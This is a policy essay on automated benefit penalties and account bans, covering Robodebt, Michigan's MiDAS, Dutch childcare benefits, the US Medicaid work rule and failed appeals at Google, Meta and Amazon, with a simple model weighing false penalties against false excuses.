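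DEWR asked the other 361 people for more information. Only 54 replied, and DEWR recommended compensation for 37 of them. People with good claims were probably more likely to reply, so the proportion with good claims was probably lower among the 307 who did not. The letters probably discouraged replies, because they gave neither the date nor any details of the cancellation, and some of the cancellations were three years old. By December 2025, 604 people had received an average of about $1,445, roughly four weeks' benefit.

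### Cancellations resume

Cancellations for four weeks without contact are a separate and much more common kind. DEWR paused them in September 2024, but software still cancelled the payments of 45 people when it should have stopped. In March 2025 DEWR paused the remaining penalties for persistent failures, according to the notes to its *Job seeker compliance data*. Ordinary suspensions continued throughout.

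On 26 October 2026, DEWR restarted the four-week cancellations, along with suspensions for people who refuse a suitable job. The power that the software misapplied to the 964 remains paused, probably until early 2027. DEWR's secretary, Duggan (2026), writes in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that the government has promised human involvement in key parts of the process before the remaining penalties return. Duggan had also made the October restart conditional on system tests and better guidance for decision makers.

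The four-week rule is the most likely to penalise people who cannot respond. The woman in the hospital example would be home after two weeks, with time to ring her provider, but after a six-week stay she could find her payment cancelled for not getting in touch.

In a joint statement, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) and four other groups say that more than 80,000 cancellations were made under these rules in the year before the pause. One of the groups, Economic Justice Australia, estimates that about 310,000 people have had payments cancelled illegally. The groups also say that people routinely wait more than three hours on DEWR's helpline for help with unfair penalties. Many people whose only difficulty is a lack of phone credit would be unable to wait that long.

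None of these numbers measures how many people were unable to make contact. Some of the 80,000 had presumably found work and had no reason to ring. Others may have been ill, in prison or without a phone, and their records would look the same. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reports that campaigners published a guide to claimants' rights when the penalties resumed. DEWR is still working on a Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards for automated decisions that Parliament required in 2022.

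### Robodebt and old payslips

Three older scandals produced far more false penalties than the Australian cancellations of 2022 to 2024. In each of them something different went wrong.

Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was an Australian government program to find people who had earned more than they reported to the benefit agency. Claimants had to report their earnings every fortnight. The program took a person's annual income from the tax office, averaged it over the fortnights of the job, or often over the whole year, and compared the average with what the person had reported.

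Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or $26,000, and then claims benefit for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her earnings are $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefit. The agency asked people like her to confirm or correct the figures. If they did not, it treated the average as their actual income and demanded money back.

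The student had complied but could not prove it, because she needed bank statements or payslips from years before, perhaps from a café that had since closed. Her legal entitlement depended on what she actually earned in each fortnight, but the program never received those figures, and the agency had made her responsible for supplying them. People who had moved house and never received the letter had no chance to supply theirs.

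When the Federal Court approved a settlement in June 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures count debts with no proper legal basis, so they may include people who had been overpaid. Nobody knows how many people looked for their payslips and could not find them.

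### Michigan and the unread questionnaire

In October 2013, Michigan began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect unemployment benefit fraud. If an employer's records did not match a claimant's, the program sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire that included a question about whether they had intentionally given false information. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking after returning to work. If a claimant did not answer within ten days, the program recorded fraud. The state could then demand repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

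These people did not know that they had to do anything. The agency might well have accepted their explanations if they had come forward, but they could not respond to a message they had never seen. Treating their silence as fraud was especially unjustified, because fraud requires intent, and someone who has not read a question shows no intent by leaving it blank.

Michigan's unemployment agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. Software alone had made 40,195 of them, and 85 per cent were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, and 44 per cent of those were wrong. The lower error rate is some evidence for involving staff, although they may have handled different sorts of cases. But their involvement was a weak safeguard, since nearly half of those findings were still wrong.

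The error rates also do not measure how many people could not comply. They include people who answered the questionnaire honestly and were still accused, and perhaps some who saw it but did not bother to reply.

### Dutch parents and the missing exception

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and checked the paperwork afterwards. Parents had to show that they had paid the full cost of care, including their own contribution. For years, if a parent had paid slightly too little, or could not produce a signature or a receipt, the authority reclaimed the benefit for the whole year. If a mother received €11,000 towards a €12,000 bill and paid only €900 of the remaining €1,000, the authority could demand all €11,000 back because she was €100 short.

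Some parents could have paid the last €100, so inability did not excuse them, but the penalty was far out of proportion to the fault. Others had paid but could not prove it, because a childcare agency had kept poor records or officials did not tell them which document was missing. Afterwards, many had no way to repay the sums demanded. The authority refused ordinary payment plans to parents whom it classed as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

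The problem here was the rule, which had no exception for small faults or hardship. A model that scored applications for risk helped choose whom to check, but officials demanded the full repayments and judges upheld them. Having an official review each demand beforehand would have changed little as long as officials believed the law left them no choice. In October 2019 the country's highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the law, and in 2020 parliament added a hardship clause.

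By 2025 roughly 69,000 people had applied for compensation, and the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. That number covers everyone the authority treated unjustly, including parents who could have complied.

### What no agency measures

These three schemes became famous because they went so badly wrong, so their error rates are a poor guide to how many people penalised by an ordinary system could not have complied. They do show that a system can wrongly penalise tens or hundreds of thousands of people before anyone stops it.

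DEWR publishes the number of job seekers in each zone, along with suspensions, demerits, capability checks and financial penalties. It does not publish how many of the people suspended could have complied. For 2018–19 it reported 2,696,196 suspensions but only 654,732 demerits that still stood at the end of the year. Some of the gap must come from people with valid reasons, and some may come from demerits that had expired or that officials had wiped, but the published totals do not separate them. DEWR also could not tell the Ombudsman how many provider decisions job seekers had challenged between 2022 and 2024.

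The number of accepted excuses would not measure how many people could not comply, because it includes people who lied successfully and leaves out those who could not get through on the phone, could not prove their story or gave up.

A better study would start with a random sample of suspensions, including those of people who never responded. Investigators independent of the provider and the agency would try to reach each person by phone, by letter and at home. They would decide separately whether the person could have attended and whether she could have given notice. They would also distinguish what was impossible from what was very hard, so that readers with different views of "ought implies can" could use the results. A second sample, of people whose excuses the provider had accepted, would show how many false excuses the present system lets through.

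A sample of 2,000 suspensions would be large enough if investigators could establish in every case whether the person could have complied. If 8 per cent could not, the margin of error would be a little over one percentage point either way. But suppose investigators settle only 1,600 cases, find that 128 of those people could not comply, and never trace the other 400. The true figure for the sample would be 6.4 per cent if all 400 could have complied and 26.4 per cent if none could. The first figure is well below the 11 per cent threshold and the second is far above it, so whether the true figure exceeds the threshold depends on the people investigators could not trace.

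Researchers could narrow that range without relying on replies to letters by matching the date of every missed appointment against hospital admissions, prison records and deaths. American states match data in a similar way for exemptions from Medicaid's work rules. There are more than a million suspensions a year, and matching would give a firm minimum for the number of people who could not attend. It could also cover past years. It would miss problems that leave no record, so the agency would still need the interviews.

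## Whether a system can tell "could not" from "would not"

A benefit agency rarely knows for certain whether someone could have complied. It may have a hospital record for one person, an unconfirmed story from another and nothing from many others, yet it must decide whether to penalise each of them. How sure it should be before penalising someone depends on how bad it would be to penalise them wrongly and how bad it would be to excuse them wrongly.

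### When a penalty does less harm than an excuse

Let p be the chance that a person who broke a rule could not have complied. Let F be the harm of a false penalty and E the harm of a false excuse. If the agency penalises the person, it makes a mistake with probability p, so the expected harm is pF. If it excuses the person, the expected harm is (1 − p)E. Penalising therefore does less harm on average only when pF is smaller than (1 − p)E, which simplifies to:

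p < E / (E + F)

Suppose that wrongly taking away a person's benefit is four times as bad as wrongly letting them keep it. The threshold is then 1/5, or 0.2. If the agency knows nothing else about a group of rule-breakers, and more than one in five of them could not comply, it does less harm by excusing them all than by penalising them all. (The 11 per cent threshold for missed appointments came from a different comparison, between a fixed rule and a reviewer who hears every excuse.)

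In an invented case, 1,000 people break a rule and 300 of them could not have complied, so p is 0.30. The agency runs a screen, such as a search of medical records, which excuses 60 per cent of those who could not comply (180 people) and 10 per cent of those who could (70 people). Of the 750 people left, 120 could not comply, so p has fallen to 0.16, which is below the threshold. On this arithmetic, penalising everyone who remains is now the better option.

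| Policy | Unable people penalised | Able people excused | Total harm, in units of E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise everyone | 300 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Excuse everyone | 0 | 700 | 700 |
| Screen, then penalise the rest | 120 | 70 | 550 |

The value of a screen depends on how differently it treats people who could not comply and people who could. If it excuses a share s of the first group and a share f of the second, it multiplies the odds that a remaining person could not comply by (1 − s)/(1 − f). In the example, this factor is 0.4/0.9, which lowers the odds from 3:7 to 4:21. For a problem that seldom leaves a record, such as undiagnosed depression, s is close to zero and the odds hardly change.

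A second screen helps only if it identifies unable people the first one missed. Searching the same hospital database again, for example, would find nobody new. If the second screen worked as well on the remaining 750 people as the first did on the original 1,000, the number of unable people facing a penalty would fall from 120 to 48.

### The people a screen misses

Each of the 120 people loses her income for something she could not avoid. The agency also caught 630 people who could have complied, but that gives her no reason to accept the penalty. A strict believer in "ought implies can" rejects the trade-off for this reason. The arithmetic allows large enough savings to outweigh a wrongful penalty, but on the strict view the agency may not wrongly penalize anyone. In the formula, this amounts to making F so large that the threshold falls to zero.

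Taken literally, the strict view would forbid almost every penalty, because no procedure is perfect, and even criminal courts convict some innocent people. The believer can reply that a court convicts only after someone has proved guilt to a high standard, while the agency penalises the 120 because a search found nothing. A more workable version of the view would allow a penalty only after the agency has made a reasonable effort to find out whether the person could comply, and would require the agency to reverse the penalty quickly if she could not.

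Milder penalties also make the trade-off easier to defend. If the agency only sent a warning, and a wrongful warning did no more harm than accepting a false excuse, the threshold would rise to 0.5.

### Arkansas tries a work rule

The United States will soon test such a system on millions of people. From 1 January 2027, many adults aged 19 to 64 on Medicaid must work, volunteer or train for at least 80 hours a month, study at least half-time, or earn at least $580 a month. The rule applies to people who qualify through the Affordable Care Act's expansion of Medicaid, a group of about 20 million, but excludes parents of children aged 13 or under, disabled veterans and people who are "medically frail", among others.

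Under the rule, if a state cannot confirm that someone complies or is exempt, it must send a notice and allow 30 days for a reply, compared with five business days in Australia. The woman who spends two weeks in hospital would have time to answer when she got home.

Medicaid is also unusually well placed to identify exempt people from its records, because it pays its members' hospital bills. An unemployment office has no such bills to search. If Medicaid's records cannot identify the people who are too ill to work, other programmes' records will probably do worse.

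Arkansas had already tried a similar rule. In June 2018 it became the first state to make some Medicaid recipients report enough hours of work, volunteering or study to keep their coverage. More than 18,000 people had lost coverage by the time a federal judge, James Boasberg, stopped the programme the following March, according to BenefitsPRO's *Federal judge rules against Medicaid work requirements in Arkansas, Kentucky* (2019). He held that the federal government had not properly considered whether the rule would help the state provide medical care, as The Nation's *A Federal Judge Strikes Down Arkansas's Medicaid Work Requirement* explains.

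In a survey of Arkansans published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019, Benjamin Sommers and colleagues estimated that more than 95 per cent of the people the policy targeted already met the requirement or qualified for an exemption. About a third of those subject to it had heard nothing about it. The 95 per cent estimate applies to everyone the rule covered, and non-compliance was presumably more common among the 18,000. But many of them had probably met the requirement or were exempt, and failed only to report it.

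Sommers and colleagues found no significant rise in employment, though they looked only at the first months. Part of the harm of a false excuse is that it weakens people's incentive to work, so if the rule has little effect on whether people work, E is smaller and the threshold for a penalty is lower.

### A diagnosis is not enough

Congress named five groups as medically frail: people who are blind or disabled, people with a substance use disorder, people with a disabling mental disorder, people whose disability significantly impairs everyday activities such as washing or dressing, and people with a serious or complex medical condition.

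In June 2026 the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) added a condition. Under its *Medicaid Program; Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026), the illness or disability of a person in one of these groups also had to "significantly impair" their ability to meet the work requirement.

CMS argued that excusing people because of a diagnosis alone would exempt people who could manage 80 hours a month. It accepted that cancer, heart disease or multiple sclerosis might prevent someone from complying, but typically did not expect asthma, diabetes or headaches to. It also feared that some states had an incentive to excuse people who were not really frail. When a group of states sued, CMS's *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) gave the example of tobacco addiction, a substance use disorder that may not affect whether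 a person can work.

The same filing defended a similar limit on a separate exemption, for people in counties where the president has declared an emergency. CMS would apply it only where the emergency affected people's ability to comply. Without a limit like this, the exemption might cover the whole country, because Donald Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025. That emergency presumably kept very few people from complying.

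CMS wants the work rule to make Medicaid a "short-term hand up" for people who are able to work, so that coverage for children, older people and disabled people comes first. It also hopes the rule will relieve isolation, and cites research linking employment with better health. But CMS says the link runs in both directions. Healthy people find it easier to work, so the research does not show that requiring work makes people healthier.

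On its face, the impairment test follows "ought implies can" more closely than Congress's list does. It excuses people because they cannot comply, whereas the list also excuses some people who can. But the test is harder to apply using medical bills, which show a person's diagnosis but not whether they can work.

States had to look for frailty in the past 12 months of medical bills before asking the person for anything. *The Medical Frailty Exemption from Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, describes the methods CMS suggested. A program might use someone's bills to score how severe their condition is, or combine a list of diagnoses with hospital stays, prescriptions and orders for medical equipment. CMS did not say what score would count as being unable to work. New applicants often have no bills on file, doctors do not record conditions consistently,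 and mental illness is particularly hard to find this way.

A cruder test can therefore do less harm than a more exact one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a list of diagnoses excuses 80 per cent of the 300 people who could not comply and 30 per cent of the 700 who could. This produces 60 false penalties and 210 false excuses. With a false penalty counted as four times as bad as a false excuse, the total harm is 450. An impairment test that excuses only 50 per cent of those who could not comply and 5 per cent of those who could produces 150 false penalties and 35 false excuses, for a total harm of 635. The impairment test makes fewer mistakes, 185 compared with 270, but does more harm because more of them are false penalties. It would do less harm only if a false penalty were less than about twice as bad as a false excuse.

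### Audits and the courts

States also had a financial reason to be strict. CMS said it would audit the lists of conditions they used, and a state could be penalized if it called people frail with "little to no support" for the claim that they could not comply. In effect, this raises E for the state. If fear of an audit makes a false excuse three times as bad for a state as for society, the state's threshold rises from 0.2 to 3/7, or about 0.43. The state would then have reason to remove a group even if two in five of its members could not comply.

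CMS treated carers differently. Someone who lives with or is related to the disabled person they look after must provide regular care, but there is no minimum number of hours. An unrelated carer who lives elsewhere must provide at least 80 hours a month. CMS explained that without a specific number, states would have to make subjective judgements and might treat similar people differently. That concern applies at least as strongly to deciding whether somebody's depression impairs them enough.

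Doctors and states objected to the frailty test. The American Medical Association (2026) told the court that it was harmful to limit the exemption to patients who could prove their impairment. Massachusetts and its fellow plaintiffs complained of "unnecessary administrative hoops" for sick people.

In July the judge, Richard Stearns, refused to block the rule because the states had not shown they were likely to suffer irreparable harm before the case ended, according to Becker's *Federal judge denies 25 states' bid to block Medicaid work rules*. On 29 October he blocked the impairment test, accepting that the states faced costly changes to their verification systems, AP's *Judge blocks Trump admin. Medicaid rule forcing sick recipients to prove frailty* (2026) reports. Morgan Henderson, an economist quoted in the AP article, thought the ruling might save coverage for people who are sick but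 "not quite sick enough".

Stearns left two other limits in place. States must still reject evidence of frailty that is more than a year old, and may accept a person's own word only once per continuous period of enrolment. He thought the government had adequately justified both. CMS plans to appeal the rest of the ruling, according to two Democratic lawmakers quoted in Inquisitr's *CMS lets states delay Medicaid coverage losses over work rule* (2026).

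### Nebraska's first figures

Nebraska introduced the work rule early, on 1 May 2026 for new applicants and 1 July for people already enrolled. At least 1,090 people had lost coverage or failed to get it when the state released its first data, according to Georgetown CCF's *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026), an analysis by a research centre that criticises the rule. The true number may be much higher, because another 4,434 applicants failed to enrol for "any other reason" and the state has not explained whether that includes trouble with the new paperwork.

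The government can point out that more than nine in ten people kept their coverage when it came up for renewal in July and August. Of those who kept it, 61 per cent were exempt, mostly because they were parents or medically frail. Another 2,449 people qualified through work or other activities, and 97 per cent of them met the income test, which a state can often check from wage records without asking anyone for documents.

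The figures for people who lost coverage at renewal are harder to interpret. Inquisitr reports that 533 people lost it, only 43 of them because they did not meet the requirement itself. The other 490, or 92 per cent, had not supplied the information the state asked for. Some of them may have been working and failed to prove it, some may have been too ill to work or to answer, and some may have been able to work and chosen not to. The state's figures do not distinguish between these groups.

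If wrongly ending someone's coverage is four times as bad as wrongly excusing them, the removals did more harm than good if at least 107 of the 533 people removed had complied, qualified for an exemption or been unable to comply. That seems quite possible, since most people in the programme qualify one way or another, but we can't tell from the figures. Amy Behnke, who runs an association of Nebraska health centres, thinks some of those removed were probably still eligible.

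*Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (Pradhan, 2026) reports that Eli McCreary of Omaha learned from a hospital that he had lost his Medicaid coverage shortly after doctors diagnosed him with kidney cancer. Medical bills are poor evidence for someone in that position because they arrive only after treatment. A newly ill person therefore has the fewest records when they have the most to deal with.

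### A six-month delay

On 13 November CMS let states choose a "hold harmless" period. Starting in January, a state that chooses it must still check whether people comply or are exempt, but it will not remove or refuse anyone merely for failing the work requirement until July 2027. Galewitz (2026) reports in *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* that states have until 11 December to decide.

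CMS presented the delay as time to improve systems. It urged states to search their own data before asking people for anything, and to test what their software does when information is missing, out of date or contradictory. Dan Brillman, the official in charge of Medicaid, said that if data can show that someone works or is exempt, "that person should not have to track down paperwork to prove it." Critics of the rule would agree with that, but they disagree with him about the people whom the data cannot identify.

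There could be many such people. The Congressional Budget Office expects the work rule to leave 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034 and to reduce federal spending by $317 billion. CMS expects enrolment to fall by about 2.3 million, according to Mondaq's *CMS Issues Interim Final Rule Imposing Medicaid Work Requirements for Expansion Populations*. The Urban Institute, a research organisation, estimates that between 3 and 7 million people could lose coverage, as Hassanein reports for the news service Stateline. These coverage estimates all count people who could have complied together with people who could not.

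### Four ways to find out

An agency can look for inability in records, take the person's word for it, ask for a doctor's note or hold an interview. This is how each method would probably treat four people who miss the same appointment:

| Method | The woman in hospital | A man with undiagnosed depression | A woman with no bus fare | The job seeker who flew to Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Excused, if the hospital shares its data | Missed | Missed | Not excused |
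| Self-declaration | Excused once she can make one | Excused only if he realises he is ill | Excused | Excused if she lies |
| Doctor's note | Excused once she can send one | Missed unless he sees a doctor | Missed | Probably not excused |
| Interview | Excused if the official can reach her | Possibly excused | Excused if the official believes her | Excused if she lies well |

Checking records is the only method that can help the woman in hospital while she is still on the ward, but it misses the man with depression and the woman who had no money for the bus. An agency that relies on any single method will therefore penalise a predictable group of people who could not comply.

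The Medicaid rule combines the methods in a sensible order. The state searches its own data, then asks for documents, and must accept other information if documents are "not reasonably available", according to Georgetown CCF's guide to the rule. But each state decides what other information is good enough, so two people with the same illness may get different answers in different states.

Self-declaration is the easiest way to reach people whose difficulties are not recorded. Under the June rule, states may rely on it throughout 2027 when they lack reliable information about a person's health. From January 2028, when the one-time limit that Stearns upheld begins, a person with a lasting illness that rarely needs treatment would have to produce evidence at a later renewal, even if nothing had changed. States must recheck frailty at least every 12 months, even for people whose condition is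 unlikely to improve.

A doctor's note moves the decision to someone with medical training, but it may reflect the doctor's attitude as much as the patient's health. KFF reports that when New Hampshire required doctors to certify that patients could not work, many primary care doctors resisted signing the forms, and patients with physical and mental illnesses struggled to get exemptions. Doctors also vary in how willing they are to help patients who ask. KFF notes that doctors also have a conflict of interest that gives them an incentive to sign, because Medicaid pays them for treating these patients.

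Interviews can uncover facts that no database holds. In Australia, half-hour phone assessments found that 51 per cent of the job seekers assessed were not capable of meeting their requirements, though that group was far from typical. At half an hour each, interviewing the 533 Nebraskans would take one official about seven weeks. CMS expects enrolment to fall by 2.3 million people, and interviewing that many would occupy fewer than 700 officials for a year. That expense is small compared with savings of $317 billion, although officials would also spend time finding people. A language model might conduct some interviews more cheaply, but it would also have to reach the people concerned.

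### How many excuses are false

Agencies restrict self-declaration partly because they expect people to lie. A Swedish experiment in 1988 lends this worry some support. Officials let a group of workers, selected by date of birth, stay off sick for two weeks instead of one before they needed a doctor's certificate. The economists Laura Hartman, Patrik Hesselius and Per Johansson later found that these workers took longer absences than colleagues under the usual rule.

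Some of the extra days were presumably taken on false excuses, but others may have been recovery time that people needed and would otherwise have cut short, so the experiment does not measure how often people lied. The incentive to lie also differs from Medicaid's, because a false claim of illness gets a healthy person a paid day off, while a false claim of frailty gets them insurance they may hardly use.

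Hugo Benítez-Silva, Moshe Buchinsky and John Rust (2004) estimated how often the American government made both kinds of mistake when awarding disability benefits. They compared its final decisions on applications in the 1990s with what the applicants told researchers about their health. They estimated that about 20 per cent of recipients were not disabled and about 60 per cent of rejected applicants were disabled. These estimates assume that applicants described their health honestly on average. If some exaggerated to researchers, there were more false awards and fewer false refusals than estimated.

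The officials in that study had medical evidence, and applicants could appeal. A program that scores medical bills has much less evidence. If the estimates are roughly right, p among the rejected applicants was about 0.6, three times the threshold in the invented case. The study is old and concerns permanent disability rather than a month's work, but it gives good reason to doubt that a strict test mostly turns away people who could have managed.

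### Who has to prove it

Under the Medicaid rule, the state must first look for proof in its own data. If it finds none, the person must provide it. Anyone who does not answer the notice can lose coverage.

A respectable argument for requiring some effort is that a tedious procedure can direct help to those who need it most, since people in real need will put up with it and others will not bother. The economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser made this point in 1982. On this view, many of the Nebraskans who never sent their documents did not much want the coverage, or knew they had no excuse.

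The argument assumes that people in greater need are at least as able to get through the procedure. In 2019, Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li tested something close to this by studying closures of local Social Security Administration offices, which made it harder to apply for disability benefits. The number of recipients in the surrounding areas fell by 16 per cent. The effects were largest for applicants with moderately severe conditions and little education, so the extra trouble did not deter only people who were well.

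Failure to answer a notice can make it more or less likely that a person was unable to comply, depending on which group replies less often. Suppose that, among the 1,000 rule-breakers in the earlier example, 60 per cent of those who could not comply fail to answer, but only 30 per cent of those who could. Then 180 unable people and 210 able ones do not reply, and p among them is 0.46, higher than the 0.30 the agency started with. An agency that penalised everyone who did not reply would disproportionately penalise people who could not comply. If the rates were reversed, because able people with no excuse mostly ignored the notice, p among those who did not reply would be 0.18, just below the threshold.

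The agency could make silence more informative by contacting people by phone, letter and text message, so that fewer stay silent merely because a letter went astray. It could also keep the burden on itself for groups it knows have trouble answering, such as people with a recorded cognitive impairment, and visit them before taking anything away.

### What the delay could reveal

States that accept the delay will be unusually well placed to find out which pattern is real. They will have a list of people who would have lost coverage, and because those people stay insured, the states will keep receiving their medical bills. By the summer of 2027, a state could look up how many of them were in hospital, having cancer treatment or receiving psychiatric care when they failed to answer. States that start removing people in January will know much less, because they will stop receiving bills for the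 people they remove.

As with Australia's suspensions, records alone would miss many people, so the state would also need independent interviews with a random sample of those who did not reply. If more than 20 per cent of those who did not reply could not have complied, anyone who thinks a false penalty is four times as bad as a false excuse should want coverage to continue until someone has made contact. The case would be stronger if others had complied but not proved it. If both groups together made up only 5 per cent of those who did not reply, removal would be better by the same reasoning, unless a false penalty were more than 19 times as bad as a false excuse.

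One difficulty with using the delay this way is that people who know nothing will happen to them before July may ignore a letter they would otherwise have answered. States could reduce this problem by looking separately at people who kept ignoring letters as July approached.

To measure false excuses, a state could take people about whom it has no records and choose at random which of them may declare their own frailty and which must send documents. Doctors with no financial interest in the result would then examine a sample from each group. The difference in the numbers excused would show how many people go unexcused because of the document requirement, and the examinations would show how many of those could have worked. Wage records would be a poor substitute for the examinations because someone who earns $580 a month already complies and has no reason to lie, so the false excuses would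 come mainly from people with no wages.

Even with good results on all of this, two legislators could agree that a screen misses 120 people in every 1,000 and still disagree about whether a healthy man getting free insurance is a quarter or a hundredth as bad as a cancer patient losing hers. A strict believer in "ought implies can" would reject any such ratio and would want the survey mainly to identify the people whose coverage the state should protect.

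## Whether appeals rescue people locked out of accounts, payments and work

Defenders of fixed rules say that anyone penalised by mistake can appeal. Social networks, banks and delivery apps provide a large-scale test of this claim, because they usually impose the penalty first and review it later if the person affected asks. Many of the people in the cases below had broken no rule, or had broken one because of something outside their control, and most were well enough to fight the decision. If appeals fail them, appeals will probably help the woman in hospital even less.

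### What an appeal asks for

An appeal can require the thing the person has lost. When Google closed the account of Mark, a father in San Francisco, in February 2021, he lost his email address and, because Google ran his phone plan, his phone number. He then could not sign in to other websites that sent security codes to that address or number. A police investigator who cleared him of any crime had been unable to reach him, and Mark first heard of the investigation from a letter ten months after Google closed his account, according to The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022).

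Some appeal forms don't let people explain why they could not comply with a rule. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users explain their appeals or add evidence (Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*). Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* that Fran Soza Martínez, a journalist in Berlin, followed a link to contest the loss of his Facebook account and read that Meta was reviewing his documents, though he had not submitted any. Meta had also closed the Instagram pages of his podcast and of an equipment-hire project because they were linked to that account.

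Banks often cannot tell customers what looked wrong. American banks are not allowed to reveal that they have reported someone for suspicious activity, and British bank staff can commit a crime by tipping off a suspect. Without being told which payment looked suspicious, a customer will not know which receipt to send.

### The medical photographs

Mark's toddler had a painful swelling on his penis. Mark took photos on his phone to track it, and the phone copied them to Google's servers. His wife rang their health care provider, where a nurse asked for pictures before a video consultation, so his wife sent some of Mark's. Two days after Mark took the photos, Google disabled his account. Its software had flagged them as possible child abuse material, and a human moderator would have checked them before Google acted.

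The rule against such images is clearly not aimed at parents tracking a child's illness, but the photos alone did not show why Mark had taken them. Having a person decide before the penalty did not protect him, because that person had little more information than the software.

Mark appealed and explained the infection. A few days later, Google refused without giving a reason. After the police cleared him, he appealed again with their report, and Google refused again. Google later told The New York Times that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness, and that they had found an older video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark could no longer watch the video, but thought it probably showed his wife and son one morning.

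A Houston father, Cassio, lost his account over similar photos the day after Mark's troubles began. A detective quickly cleared him after reading his messages to the paediatrician. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices* reports that Google never restored either father's account, though one father got back some data that Google had given to the police.

Google has since changed its process and now says it may issue a warning or restrict some services instead of closing the whole account. Users can appeal twice, and a reviewer considers any new information in the second appeal. A father in Mark's position could then submit his son's medical records. Whether that would help depends on how reviewers weigh such evidence, and in Mark's case a police report was not enough.

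### Meta's account bans

In March 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said it would give AI more control over which accounts to close and over appeals. That month it flagged Camille Hanson's accounts for fraud and deception. Hanson runs an English-teaching business from Portugal and has nearly a million followers. She appealed, but a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not ask for another review, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026).

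Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had taken control of them, so she could not keep them within the rules. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and messaged Meta's staff on LinkedIn. None of this worked until The New York Times intervened.

An American user named Urbina said that Meta rejected her appeal against a similar accusation in less than a minute. ABC7 News' *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts* reports that Meta restored her account after the station asked about it. According to the NZ Herald, Google restored a woman named Watkins's account one day after a reporter's inquiry, following more than a month of failed attempts. In both cases, the company could recognise the mistake once somebody looked properly. Reporters naturally write about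 the cases they helped to solve, so we cannot conclude from them that ordinary appeals never work.

Paying for support did not always help. Ann Austin, who founded an artists' platform in Hamburg, bought Meta subscriptions that promised access to human support. She reached a person only once, but that person could not help, and Meta closed the page permanently. A woman in Toronto could reach only chatbots, according to CP24's *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026).

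Meta replies that older tools had banned the five accounts The New York Times asked about, and that its newest tools make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human staff and find 10 per cent more violations. These figures are averages for enforcement against content, so they may not hold for account closures, and they do not measure appeals. If the 13 per cent is a rate per decision, and the new tools act 10 per cent more often, total mistakes would fall by only about 4 per cent.

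Employees interviewed by the Guardian say that some review teams have lost a third to a half of their staff and that users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected (Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Software that makes fewer mistakes can still leave more people permanently locked out if nobody corrects those mistakes.

### Frozen money and rejected faces

During the pandemic, several American states paid unemployment benefits on prepaid cards issued by Bank of America. From the autumn of 2020, when cardholders reported payments they had not made, the bank often relied on an automated fraud filter instead of investigating. The filter could reject the report and freeze the card, so people who reported a theft could lose access to the rest of their benefits. In 2022 two federal regulators fined the bank $225 million and ordered it to compensate customers.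 One of them, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, found that the bank had given people little recourse when there was no fraud.

In this case, a complaint could trigger the penalty. A right to appeal doesn't protect people if the company treats the appeal as further evidence of fraud.

Many banks and agencies now also check people's identity with software that compares their face with a photo. WIRED reported in October 2025 on people whose faces such systems fail to recognise. One of them, Autumn Gardiner, has a genetic condition that affects her facial muscles. When she tried to change her name on her driving licence in Connecticut, the system repeatedly rejected her photos. Face Equality International, a campaign group, estimates that more than 100 million people worldwide live with a facial difference.

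Gardiner was who she said she was but could not prove it in the form the system accepted. She was at least in an office with staff. Someone who fails the same check on a phone, and whose appeal begins with another selfie, will probably fail again for the same reason.

### Drivers and couriers

Stephen Normandin spent almost four years delivering parcels in Phoenix for Amazon Flex, which pays drivers to use their own cars. Amazon then notified him by automated email that his rating had fallen too low and that it was ending his contract. In a 2021 Bloomberg investigation, he said Amazon had penalised him for things he could not control, such as locked apartment complexes. Another driver found a nail in her tyre and returned her parcels to the depot, as Amazon's support staff had told her to. Her rating dropped from "great" to "at risk" because the system counted this as abandoning the route.

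Both drivers gave reasons, and the second had followed instructions. Amazon gave dismissed drivers ten days to appeal, and those who lost could pay $200 to go to arbitration. Normandin appealed and lost. Amazon said the drivers' complaints were anecdotal and did not represent most people's experience.

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire, had to send selfies so that software could confirm he was the account holder. Uber asked for them more and more often, and in 2021 it removed him from the app because of "continued mismatches". He had asked for a person to look at his photos. He brought a discrimination claim with support from his union and Britain's equality regulator, and it ended in a financial settlement in March 2024.

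By then Uber had restored Manjang's account. The company denied that automated face checks had caused him to lose access, and said its process included robust human review. Because the case settled, no tribunal decided who was right. Manjang got a remedy, but it took nearly three years and funding from two organisations, and few couriers have such support.

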